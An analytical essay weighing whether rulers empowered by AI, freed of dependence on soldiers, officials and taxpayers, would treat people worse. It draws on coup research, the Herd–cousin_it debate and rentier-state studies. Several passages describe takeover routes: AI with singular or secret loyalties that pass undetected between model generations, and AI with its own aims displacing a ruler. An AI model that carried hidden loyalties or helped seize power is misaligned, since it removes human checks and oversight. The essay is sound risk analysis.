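# How far the behavior of past rulers predicts that of rulers empowered by AI

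## What rulers have depended on and what AI could change

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders and to grow the food and pay the taxes that keep the state going. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end that dependence. An *AI-empowered ruler* is a person or group whose control of advanced AI lets it govern without other people's cooperation. It could be a president, a company's board or a small coalition.

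Every ruler so far has needed other people. To predict how a ruler who didn't need them would treat people, we have to start with past rulers and work out how much of their conduct came from that need.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

A ruler's *dependence* is the need for other people's labor, taxes, administration or armed force. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the point that even dictators have this need. Armies consist of people, civil servants do the governing and a broad workforce produces the wealth, so some power is spread through society even without elections.

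A ruler does not need active support from most soldiers. Davidson told Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, from August 2025, that he finds Naunihal Singh's account of military coups in the book *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. Singh argues that a coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to, because nobody wants to fight on the losing side. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that they have already won and occupy a few well-known buildings. If no one contradicts them, the announcement becomes more believable. Davidson reckons that a tenth of the armed forces could be enough, provided the rest cannot find out what their colleagues think. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. But a ruler still needs most soldiers to stand aside, and they can refuse to do so.

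Officials also constrain a ruler, because they use their own judgment in applying orders, and some refuse or go to the press when they think an order is illegal. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Davidson points out that a leader who is dismantling the checks on his power has to offer his supporters a plausible ideology, which limits how openly he can seize power.

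Governments also have an economic reason to look after their citizens. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says this is because happy and healthy people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. The profile also notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wanted to do something on that scale had to persuade, pay or force a great many people to do the work.

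Rulers can depend on people they force to work, as a slave owner depends on slaves. Dependence gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive and working, and sometimes to bargain with them, but it has never guaranteed decent treatment.

### What advanced AI would replace

Forethought had in mind AI systems far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. They would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them. These projections rest on large assumptions,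 but the argument depends only on machines becoming good and cheap enough to do the work of a state.

If they do, a whole workforce could answer to one person. A system has *singular loyalty* if developers train it to carry out the instructions of one person or one small group, who need not earn or keep its allegiance. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy combat robots during a standoff with a rival power and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Davidson thinks a president could argue openly for such a design on the grounds that he is the commander-in-chief and that drones have never checked the legality of their orders before. Forethought accepts that military systems would get a lot of scrutiny, but a war scare could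 cut it short.

Developers could also build in a *secret loyalty*. The system would do its job and pass its security tests until the person it secretly obeys gave an order. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and instruct it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successor, until one of them was running an army's drones. In April 2025 researchers could already train models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude, easy to detect and laborious to produce. It is unclear whether concealment will improve faster than detection. Forethought accepts that detection will improve too, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

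With *exclusive access*, a handful of executives or officials would keep the strongest systems to themselves. This becomes more likely as rising training costs drive out smaller developers and companies hold back their most dangerous capabilities for good safety reasons. Many researchers now need access to the best models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, a company can do without the researchers. One person might end up commanding millions of systems that are better than any human strategist or hacker.

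Each of these makes the others easier. A head of state with the only first-rate AI strategic adviser can ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. A chief executive with the only first-rate AI researchers can give AI systems loyalties that no one else can detect.

Power might still stay distributed. 80,000 Hours lists some reasons: AI research may not accelerate itself, or may do so only briefly, so that laggards catch up, and commercial competition may keep giving consumers access to strong models. These objections apply more to the risk of one group having exclusive access to strong AI than to the risk of an openly loyal robot army. Davidson thinks a president could use such an army to take power without a brilliant AI strategist, because getting the robots to obey and then doing what you want is an obvious strategy.

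### Why the historical record is hard to read

What a ruler does depends on four things:

- *preferences*: what the ruler wants, including how much other people's lives matter to him or her;
- *incentives*: what the ruler stands to gain or lose by treating people well or badly;
- *information*: what the ruler knows about the country and about the likely effects of a decision;
- *capacity*: what the ruler is able to get done.

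History shows rulers' goodwill only in combination with the risk of revolt and the limits of their knowledge and staff. A king may have taxed his villages lightly because he was kind, because he feared a revolt, because he didn't know how much grain they held, or because he had too few collectors to fetch it, and the tax rolls would look the same in each case.

AI would change the last three directly. A loyal machine workforce removes much of the ruler's incentive to keep people content. It also adds capacity, because the ruler can enforce laws that no one had the staff to enforce before. Exclusive access to superhuman analysis makes the ruler better informed, at least if the ruler asks for honest answers. The arrival of the machines doesn't directly change the ruler's preferences in a comparable way. Preferences may shift later as the ruler gets used to power, and different people may come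 to rule, but those are separate mechanisms with their own evidence.

It is hard to infer rulers' preferences from their past actions when those actions also brought in money. Suppose a clinic costs a ruler 100 and brings back 120 in taxes from healthier workers. A ruler who cares nothing for the patients would build it, and so would a devoted one, so a historian could not tell them apart by counting clinics. Now suppose machines do the patients' work, and the clinic brings back nothing. Only a ruler who values the patients' health at 100 or more will still build it, and the earlier record gives little evidence of which rulers would have done so.

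The same problem applies to harm. Suppose a ruler burned villages because the empty land was worth more to him than the people living on it. The burning shows that he cared about the villagers less than he valued the land, but not that he would burn villages for nothing. He might have hated the villagers, been indifferent to them, or wished them mildly well but wanted the land more. The difficulty of inferring motives from behavior therefore weakens both pessimistic and optimistic predictions. The common claim that rulers lose a restraint when they stop depending on people is only one implication of this difficulty.

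Call a pattern *transferable* if it would hold for AI-empowered rulers as it did for past ones. Three tests help to decide:

1. **Is the cause of the pattern still present?** If rulers did something because they needed taxes, and the new ruler does not need taxes, the pattern loses its footing.
2. **Does history contain cases near the new conditions?** No past ruler was free of dependence, but some were much freer than others. If the pattern weakens as one moves toward the freer ones, that is evidence about the direction of change, even if it stops well short of the end point.
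3. **Would the same kind of person rule?** A pattern found among hereditary monarchs or army officers may reflect how those people came to power.

Davidson told Filan that soldiers in Ghana took power in a coup, and that dissatisfaction with their government then spread through so many parts of society that they eventually handed power to a more democratic one. If this case is typical, a junta that loses society's cooperation gives up power.

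According to Davidson, the cause was that the country could not function well unless the rest of society cooperated. He concludes that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse. He also notes that soldiers belong to the society they come from, so a government that is plainly failing is failing their families too. Robots have no families, so neither part of the cause applies to a ruler who needs nobody.

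Ghana's military rulers depended on almost everyone, so their situation was at the opposite extreme from the one AI could create. Governments that live on oil revenue are closer to it, because their income does not come from their citizens' work. Ghana's rulers also only partly resemble the people who might seize power with AI, because they were all career officers. According to Forethought, the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup include heads of AI projects and heads of state as well as military officials.

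The pattern does not transfer to a ruler who has replaced everyone with AI. It could still hold for one who has replaced only the soldiers, because doctors, engineers and clerks can stop work. The Ghana example also has a weakness, because Davidson tells it in a few sentences and gives a single explanation. Juntas can also leave power because their officers fall out. If that happened in Ghana, the test of cause has to be redone with the officers' disagreement as the cause.

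### Partial and complete independence, transition and settled rule

The distinction between replacing some people and replacing all of them matters in the Ghana example and more generally. Under *partial independence*, machines do certain kinds of work and the ruler still needs people for the rest. Those who are hard to replace keep their bargaining power, which may be considerable even if they are few. Under *complete independence*, no human group could damage the ruler by withdrawing its cooperation. A tenth of an army may be enough to take a capital in a coup, but that does not mean a tenth of the officials, or a tenth of the power-station engineers, could run the country afterwards.

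A ruler with a machine workforce still needs chips, electricity and repairs, and he needs people for as long as they make the chips. He also needs the machines to be as loyal as they seem. Davidson considers a president who believes his robot army is loyal when its AI has aims of its own. Davidson thinks the coup would still succeed, but that the AI would later displace the president.

A ruler may behave very differently during the *transition*, while power is still contested, than during *settled rule*, which begins once his power is secure. *Secure power* is power that no rival, subordinate or uprising can realistically take away. During the transition he has allies to reward and a public to reassure. Davidson expects that a president with loyal drones would probably have them send protesters home instead of shooting them, because he still benefits from being seen as legitimate. This prediction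 is about the transition, and the incentive behind it fades as his power becomes secure. Forethought points out that a new ruler could replace even his closest supporters with AI after the coup, so his generosity toward them beforehand is weak evidence of how he will treat them later.

A ruler can have either security or independence without the other. One whose robots police the whole country no longer needs his people, but he may still face a foreign rival with robots of its own. An old dynasty without serious challengers is nearly the opposite case, since it has little to fear but depends on its peasants for grain. Most of the historical evidence comes from rulers who were both dependent and insecure, so it is hard to say which condition produced their behavior.

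### How far replacement had gone by October 2026

Some of the clearest figures come from software development at AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

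People at Anthropic still choose the goals, direct the work and review it, but their part in this is shrinking too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. The rise is more informative than either percentage, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the human choice left room for improvement and used its own model as the judge.

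Outside the laboratories, AI use was more mixed when last measured, almost a year ago. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as people working together with the model and 45% as people handing it a task to complete. The first share had risen since the previous report, and the second had fallen. These figures count conversations rather than jobs.

Writing code is also very different from collecting taxes or controlling a street. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance for the automation of all occupations only by 2116. The gap between their answers to two such similar questions suggests that they had no settled view, and the survey predates today's coding agents. No government yet rules without human staff. Rulers still need mostly the same kinds of people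 to fight, administer and pay taxes as they always have, and any ruler now in office is at most partly independent of them.

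## Three views of how such rulers would behave

There are three main views of how an AI-empowered ruler would treat people. On the *dependence view*, past rulers treated people tolerably because they needed them, and a ruler who no longer needs them will treat them worse. On the *security view*, fear, scarcity and bad information made past rulers cruel, and a ruler free of all three would behave better. On the *values view*, an unconstrained ruler does what he or she wants, so the outcome depends on who rules and whether that person's values change.

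In a written debate in 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, defended the security view against the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who holds a version of the dependence view. Each privately sent the other a statement, then revised it in response to the other's. After about ten rounds over a month, both were ready to stop, and they published their statements, though they still disagreed. Herd's case had outgrown the format, so he published the full version separately as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

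Neither debater wants anyone to build a superintelligence that obeys a particular person. cousin_it would prefer no powerful AI at all, or AI that acts on human morality. Herd would prefer a slowdown or a pause, and thinks it safer not to build such systems until people understand them better. They are arguing about which of two bad outcomes is worse: a few people controlling obedient AI, or everyone having it. Herd said afterwards that they had partly been making separate, compatible points, but still disagreed about how dangerous a single ruler would be.

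### Dependence as the restraint

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the dependence view an economic form, which they call the *intelligence curse*. They model it on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many such countries are *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. The argument runs as follows:

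1. States and companies look after people for two reasons. People earn them money, and people can take their power away by voting or revolting.
2. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, people earn them nothing, so a school no longer pays for itself.
3. Once AI runs the police and the army, people can't threaten them either.
4. States and companies compete, so one that keeps spending heavily on people falls behind one that spends the money on AI.
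5. They therefore stop investing in people, who have no means left of making them start again.

Drago and Laine point out that technology companies do their engineers' laundry because engineers are hard to replace, not because the laundry makes money. They use schools to answer the objection that some jobs will always go to humans. Parents may well still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them, and parents without wages couldn't.

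They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of a state that lived off AI that keeps improving. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell when the curse is taking hold. Taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil brings in about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to pay as large a share as oil does in those two countries, governments would have much less reason to care what their citizens earn.

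Norway shows that a state can live partly on oil and still treat its people very well. Drago and Laine attribute this to the working democracy and competent civil service it had before it found oil. They doubt that fear of revolt would make an autocracy with advanced AI treat its people as well, because it could spot a revolt early and take back any concessions later.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from money to everything a state does. People steer their governments deliberately, by voting for instance, but they also steer them just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. They look at three places where it works:

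- *Taxes.* A government that lives on its citizens' work has to help them become productive. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, autocrats who invested in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.
- *Security forces.* Soldiers and police can turn on a government that harms the people they come from, or refuse its orders.
- *Law.* People write and interpret the rules as well as enforcing them. AI could produce law so complex that citizens would need AI to deal with it at all.

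A state that had automated all three might look better for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. People would still vote, but their votes would have less influence. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences to manage. All of this could happen without a coup. Even a generous policy, such as supporting everyone out of taxes on AI, could contribute by making citizens dependent on the state while removing the state's dependence on them.

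David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's coauthors, summarized the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. If citizens no longer had jobs, he expects many would campaign full-time for larger payments, and the state would come to see them as a nuisance. He also mentions North Korea, where the government needs people's labor but gives them almost no say in how they are governed.

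cousin_it argues from the difference in power and not from the state's budget. In his reading of history, people usually fared worse when the power over them was more absolute and less accountable. Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. An AI-empowered ruler would have no use for forced labor, but the early United States had no need of Native Americans either, and that didn't protect them. cousin_it is no more reassured by a ruler so rich that he could easily spare something for the creatures he likes best. Such a ruler might keep a few of us and discard the rest, or create new beings that please him more. Even a ruler who wanted to do good could force his religion or ideology on everyone.

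The loss of incentive is the best-supported premise of this view, since it follows almost directly from what the machines are supposed to do. But rulers who lose the incentive to treat people well won't necessarily treat them badly. To explain why they would, Drago, Laine and Kulveit's group rely largely on competition: a state that spends on its people loses ground to one that doesn't. This is plausible while power is still contested, but it doesn't apply to a sole ruler whose power is secure. Kulveit's scenario is only partly about rulers, since even the politicians at the top may lose control of events. To predict bad treatment under a secure ruler, the dependence view also has to assume that rulers' goodwill is too weak to make them treat people as well as self-interest once did.

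### Insecurity, scarcity and ignorance as causes of cruelty

Herd accepts that powerful people have often been cruel, but thinks the usual explanation is wrong. His argument has five steps:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm. This includes most powerful people, whose temperaments are only modestly worse than average.
2. People behave worse under threat and in competition, and better when they are safe. Over the years their circumstances also change their character.
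3. Every past ruler was in danger. Many risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. They could often get richer only by taking from others, and their advisers had reasons to lie to them.
4. A sole ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could have almost anything without taking it from anyone, and could learn the truth by asking.
5. Such a ruler would therefore treat people better, and would become a better person over time.

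Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that a secure ruler's beliefs and values would become more coherent. This would be good if they were good on balance to begin with, and very bad if they weren't.

Herd claims that past rulers mostly practiced *instrumental cruelty*, harm done to gain revenue, land or safety rather than for its own sake. His example is the last period of Russian serfdom, when nobles worked their serfs hard for the income and some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin. Sadism seems to have been rare. Herd says he learned about serfdom by asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his theory but does little to test it.

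Herd also blames ignorance. A regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in the following years. Herd reckons that under dictatorships, famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he says the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. This is a large qualification, because better information would not save people whose deaths the ruler had already accepted.

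Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90–99% if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they want. By a good outcome he means roughly one that the people living in it, and many of the most thoughtful people alive today, would approve of. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler, someone extreme in sadism or lack of empathy, at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. These ranges leave at most a 9% chance of anything in between.

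Herd gives these numbers confidently, though he describes his uncertainty as large. He says that the psychological literature supports him only indirectly, that he has spent limited time on the question, and that he found almost no one else who had analyzed it closely. He considers his guesses as unreliable as the historical analogies he criticizes. He didn't calculate the figures, so they mostly show how strongly he believes the five steps.

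He also lists ways in which a ruler who isn't a monster could do great damage. The ruler might refuse to recognize that conscious AI systems matter morally, want an empty universe for the sake of solitude, or insist on being worshipped. Herd admits that leaders surround themselves with flatterers and tend to stick with bad decisions, and that they may order their AI to flatter them too. This could lead to some degree of *lock-in*, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change. cousin_it thinks that rulers will insist on an AI that never second-guesses them, which would rule out the honest adviser in Herd's fourth step.

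One reader of Herd's essay called it wishful thinking. The reader argued that decent people are those who don't hurt others even when they would profit from it, and that someone who tortures people for a small profit is evil even if he wouldn't do it for nothing. Herd answered that profit stops being a motive once a ruler's AI can outproduce everyone else. That is a fair reply about profit, but a ruler may also want admiration, obedience or a particular kind of society, which he can get only from people and not from greater production.

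In the discussion of the debate, another reader argued that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control the culture to keep the public's opinion of him high. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but replied that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want, and that the fear of losing face is much milder than the fear of having one's family tortured.

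Herd simplified his core argument in the same discussion. A ruler who cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about making them suffer only has to tell the AI to improve their lives, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on power improving anyone's character. It also makes the outcome depend entirely on what the ruler already values, so it amounts to the values view with an optimistic guess about the average ruler.

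### One ruler or many armed rivals

Herd also claims that one ruler would be safer than many people who each control powerful AI. He limits this claim to AI that could threaten all of humanity, for instance by designing new superweapons or quickly building still stronger AI. He thinks wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer.

With stronger systems, he argues, defenders would have to stop every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works. Whoever strikes first may win outright. Preventing such attacks would take surveillance of every workshop and data center, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. Rivals would also fear one another, and on Herd's account such fear made earlier rulers cruel. He adds that a small cooperative group would probably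 be safer than one person, and that he would be undecided about the comparison if he weren't also worried about AI systems with aims of their own.

cousin_it replies that defenders get better technology too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone. He also argues that sharing power with the people it affects has usually gone well, and says that the famines India suffered under British rule stopped with independence. But India's voters did not each acquire a weapon that could kill millions, so the example supports sharing political control more than it supports sharing dangerous technology.

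Other writers accept part of Herd's reasoning but still see serious drawbacks in the result. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes the United States and China jointly taking over the AI supply chain to keep dangerous systems from spreading, which would leave the rest of humanity at the mercy of two governments. 80,000 Hours agrees that a single developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and that wars between great powers and the misuse of bioweapons would become less likely. But it warns that the race to become that developer could be more dangerous than today's competition, and it sees other ways to manage these risks, such as regulation and international agreements.

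This comparison doesn't settle how a sole ruler would behave, since someone could expect that ruler to be terrible and still agree with Herd that the alternative is worse.

### The ruler's own values

On the values view, the absence of constraints lets a ruler's wishes take effect without making the ruler better or worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues for this by looking at what causes harm. Most deaths from infection and hunger are unintended, and such deaths have fallen dramatically since 1800 as technology improved. If technology keeps improving until people can control nearly everything that happens to them, the harm that remains will increasingly depend on the *terminal preferences* of those in charge, the things they want for their own sake. Making AI reliably obedient doesn't help if the wrong person gives the orders, because an AI that faithfully served Stalin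 would bring about what Stalin wanted.

David Althaus makes a similar point about politics. Many of today's disputes are about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. If no one needed a job, the remaining disputes would mostly be about what people ultimately value, and fanatics are least willing to compromise on that.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It finds fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800. Those ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all events that killed more than 100,000 people. The two exceptions are Leopold's Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War, driven mainly by competition between states. The essay describes many of its classifications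 as uncertain. The rulers concerned were also insecure and dependent on their people, so the count shows that values can do enormous damage in combination with other pressures, but not how much they would do alone.

A survey of 1,084 people, reported in the same essay, bears more directly on Herd's claim that nearly everyone wishes others well. Some respondents agreed that hell ought to exist, if it doesn't, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. They made up between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

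Answering a survey doesn't punish anyone, and many of these people might be unwilling to carry out such a punishment. The national figures are also rough, because most of these countries had at most a few hundred respondents. Still, the answers suggest a gap in Herd's reasoning. Someone can have far more empathy than sadism, wish most people well, and still believe that justice requires the endless torment of tens of millions. Security and abundance wouldn't obviously remove that belief, because it doesn't come from fear or need.

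Herd's hope depends heavily on *moral reflection*, which means examining and revising one's values in light of arguments and evidence. But fanatics regard doubt as a sin, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that some might keep their values even after careful thought. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* also describes people who enjoy making others suffer, who would not necessarily be making a mistake that better arguments could correct.

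Some defenders of the values view point to the period between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, yet wars between states and mass atrocities were relatively rare. They infer that a large imbalance of power is dangerous when fanatics hold it but fairly safe when people with liberal democratic norms do. The parallel is loose because American presidents needed voters, soldiers and taxpayers throughout, so their restraint may have come from dependence on these groups as well as from their values.

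Critics reply that values change, so a ruler who starts out benevolent may not stay that way. People would need a way to correct him even if he resisted, and that is itself a form of power. If the critics are right, a ruler whose power nobody can take away can't be reliably kept good, and those who hold the values view must show that good values would last without outside pressure.

If values decide the outcome, it also matters how many people's values count. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between 10,000 and a million power-holders would give the best chance of a near-ideal future, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out fairness and the kind of person likely to win a struggle for power, both of which would probably favor sharing power even more widely.

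### What 80,000 Hours puts on each side

The 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration draws on all three views and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. It gives some weight to the intuition that a handful of people shouldn't decide everyone's future, and describes its more specific arguments as brittle.

The profile describes two routes to tyranny. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and some may actively want to do harm. Others may start out with good intentions, but they will be tempted to ignore people's interests when those become inconvenient, and nothing will happen to them if they do. The profile calls this second route corruption, but the ruler's character needn't change. The ruler may behave worse only because acting badly no longer has consequences, as the dependence view predicts.

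Its historical example is the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The case fits all three views. The regime had no elections or courts to restrain it, it feared enemies inside and outside the country, and it had a fanatical ideology. It also depended on the labor of the people it was killing, which is evidence against the idea that dependence reliably protects people. Since the regime was never secure, the case can't show what its leaders would have done without that fear.

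80,000 Hours argues that even a benevolent ruler could leave the world much worse than it might have been. Most people would have no political say, which many consider unjust in itself, and the future would reflect fewer values and ways of life. Mistakes might also go unquestioned, as if Roman or Victorian moral blind spots had become permanent policy. 80,000 Hours grants that a ruler who cared about finding out what is right might do more moral reflection than would otherwise happen, but thinks this reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience.

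The harm could also last, because strikes and uprisings would no longer work. Dictators have always died, but an AI government could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. A single world power would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

On the other side, the profile offers three reasons why things might turn out tolerably:

- AI could create so much wealth that most people live better than the richest do today, if those in power allow it.
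- Autocrats censor and torture partly to protect themselves, and a ruler who could never lose power would no longer have that reason, though spite and ideology would remain.
- The people who come out on top may be unusually competent, or may have taken power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI.

80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments especially convincing, but thinks they deserve some weight. The argument about repression applies only once a ruler's power is secure. During the transition, a ruler close to permanent power has more to lose than any earlier autocrat, and so may repress people more harshly.

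### Where the views part

Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether competition will ever end. Herd mainly describes a world in which one ruler has won and AI produces more than anyone could use. cousin_it doesn't believe in such a world, because rivals can use up any amount of wealth competing, and whoever refuses to compete gets taken over. Herd thinks intense competition would probably not last long, and even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. If cousin_it is right about competition, Herd's prediction may never apply, even if he understands people well.

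The two also disagree about what past behavior shows about human goodness. cousin_it treats history as an upper limit on it, arguing that if people were as kind as Herd believes, rich societies wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness. Herd answers that people in the past had to give something up to be kind. To settle this, it would help to know how rulers behaved when they had little use for people's work, and what the powerful did when helping required very little sacrifice.

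Power may also damage the person who holds it. The damage might come from the struggle to gain and keep power, in which case security should help. Or having power over others might be enough to cause it, and security would only give the damage more time. Past rulers nearly always had both the power and the struggle, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two using their biographies.

The main uncertainties for the values view are who would win such power and whether they would ever change their minds. If the process of gaining power favors ruthless people, Herd's average human is a poor guide to the eventual ruler. An honest AI adviser could partly offset this, but only if the ruler wants to hear the truth and is willing to act on it.

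## Rulers who live on oil or aid instead of taxes

Rulers of rentier states need little of their people's money, though they still need people. Political scientists have studied these states since the 1970s, and their work helps test the dependence view.

### How outside income weakens citizens

A rentier state's income mostly comes from abroad and goes straight to the government, and few people do the work that earns it. The theory runs as follows:

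1. The government receives a large income from oil, or from something similar such as pipeline fees.
2. It can therefore tax its citizens lightly or not at all.
3. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it. The government has less reason to offer them one.
4. The government can spend the money on *patronage*, meaning jobs and favors for supporters. It can also keep businesses and associations reliant on state funds, so that no independent group grows strong enough to make demands.
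5. It can pay for more police and soldiers to deal with anyone it hasn't won over.

The idea that taxation leads to representation comes from the history of England and France, where monarchs who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who paid it. It may not hold everywhere. The political scientist John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East caused revolts but did not lead people to demand democracy. Even if he is right, a ruler could use oil money to stay in power by paying for patronage and police.

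### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test, covering 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether its oil exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the state already was. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points.

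Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs far more people and brings the state less money.

Ross then tried to find out why oil had this effect. If low taxes were the reason, the effect should shrink once he took taxes into account, and it did, by 17%. Taking government spending into account reduced it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. The tax result disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to influence the outcome. His data are therefore consistent with the theory, but leave most of the effect unexplained.

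There is better evidence that oil pays for arms. Luck partly decides whether an exploration well finds oil, and Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil and Conflict*, used this to estimate the effects of discoveries. They found that discoveries raised military spending in non-democracies, but found little robust evidence that discoveries caused political violence. So these governments probably weren't arming to fight a civil war that oil had started. They may have wanted the arms for use against their own people or their neighbors.

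The main weakness of Ross's study is that it largely compares different countries. Many oil states are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that might have been autocratic without oil. When Ross controlled for that region, the effect of oil fell by about 60%. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, took up this problem with data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against level of democracy for each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only 8 of them and to rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a comparison of 163 countries, oil income went with slightly more democracy, if anything. They concluded that there was no resource curse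 of this kind.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the late 1970s but wrong about the years since. Only a few countries produced much oil until the 1940s, and foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in the developing world until the 1970s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

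Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.70% for countries without oil, 1.56% for those with it, and only 0.74% for the biggest producers. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, which is why Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil hindered democracy when they compared those states with their own past, but the rest of the world democratized further and faster.

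The result holds when Andersen and Ross compare countries with their own past and when they use turning points other than 1980, though the size of the effect varies. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because the records of it are too poor. Something else that changed around 1980, such as foreign support for friendly oil states, could have contributed.

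Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Ross reached the same conclusion in his review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), and added that oil increases some kinds of corruption. If nationalization caused this effect, oil did little for a ruler until he controlled the income from it. AI might work the same way. If a company beyond the government's reach kept the profits from AI, a government whose economy ran on AI would still need its taxpayers, and the company would become more independent of the public instead.

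### Whether the money reaches the people

A ruler who can't be voted out may still build hospitals. Some theorists expect oil-rich rulers to buy the public's loyalty with generous welfare. Others expect them to neglect the public, because oil can make a small elite rich without a healthy workforce.

Evidence on how people fare in resource-rich states is mixed. *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (2014) cites several studies that link resource wealth to worse health and health care. In Angola, one of Africa's largest oil exporters, the rich have had heavily subsidized private care while the rural poor lacked even the most basic treatment. Yet worldwide, oil income appears to be associated with better human development. High-income oil states in the Middle East and North Africa account for that whole effect, so the average is a poor guide to how oil affects rulers in general.

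The claim that oil slows economic growth is also weaker than it looks. James (2014), in *The Resource Curse*, argues that resource-rich countries grow slowly mainly because the resource industry itself grows slowly, and finds little evidence that their other industries suffer. This weakens the economic part of the analogy behind the intelligence curse, but not the part about political power.

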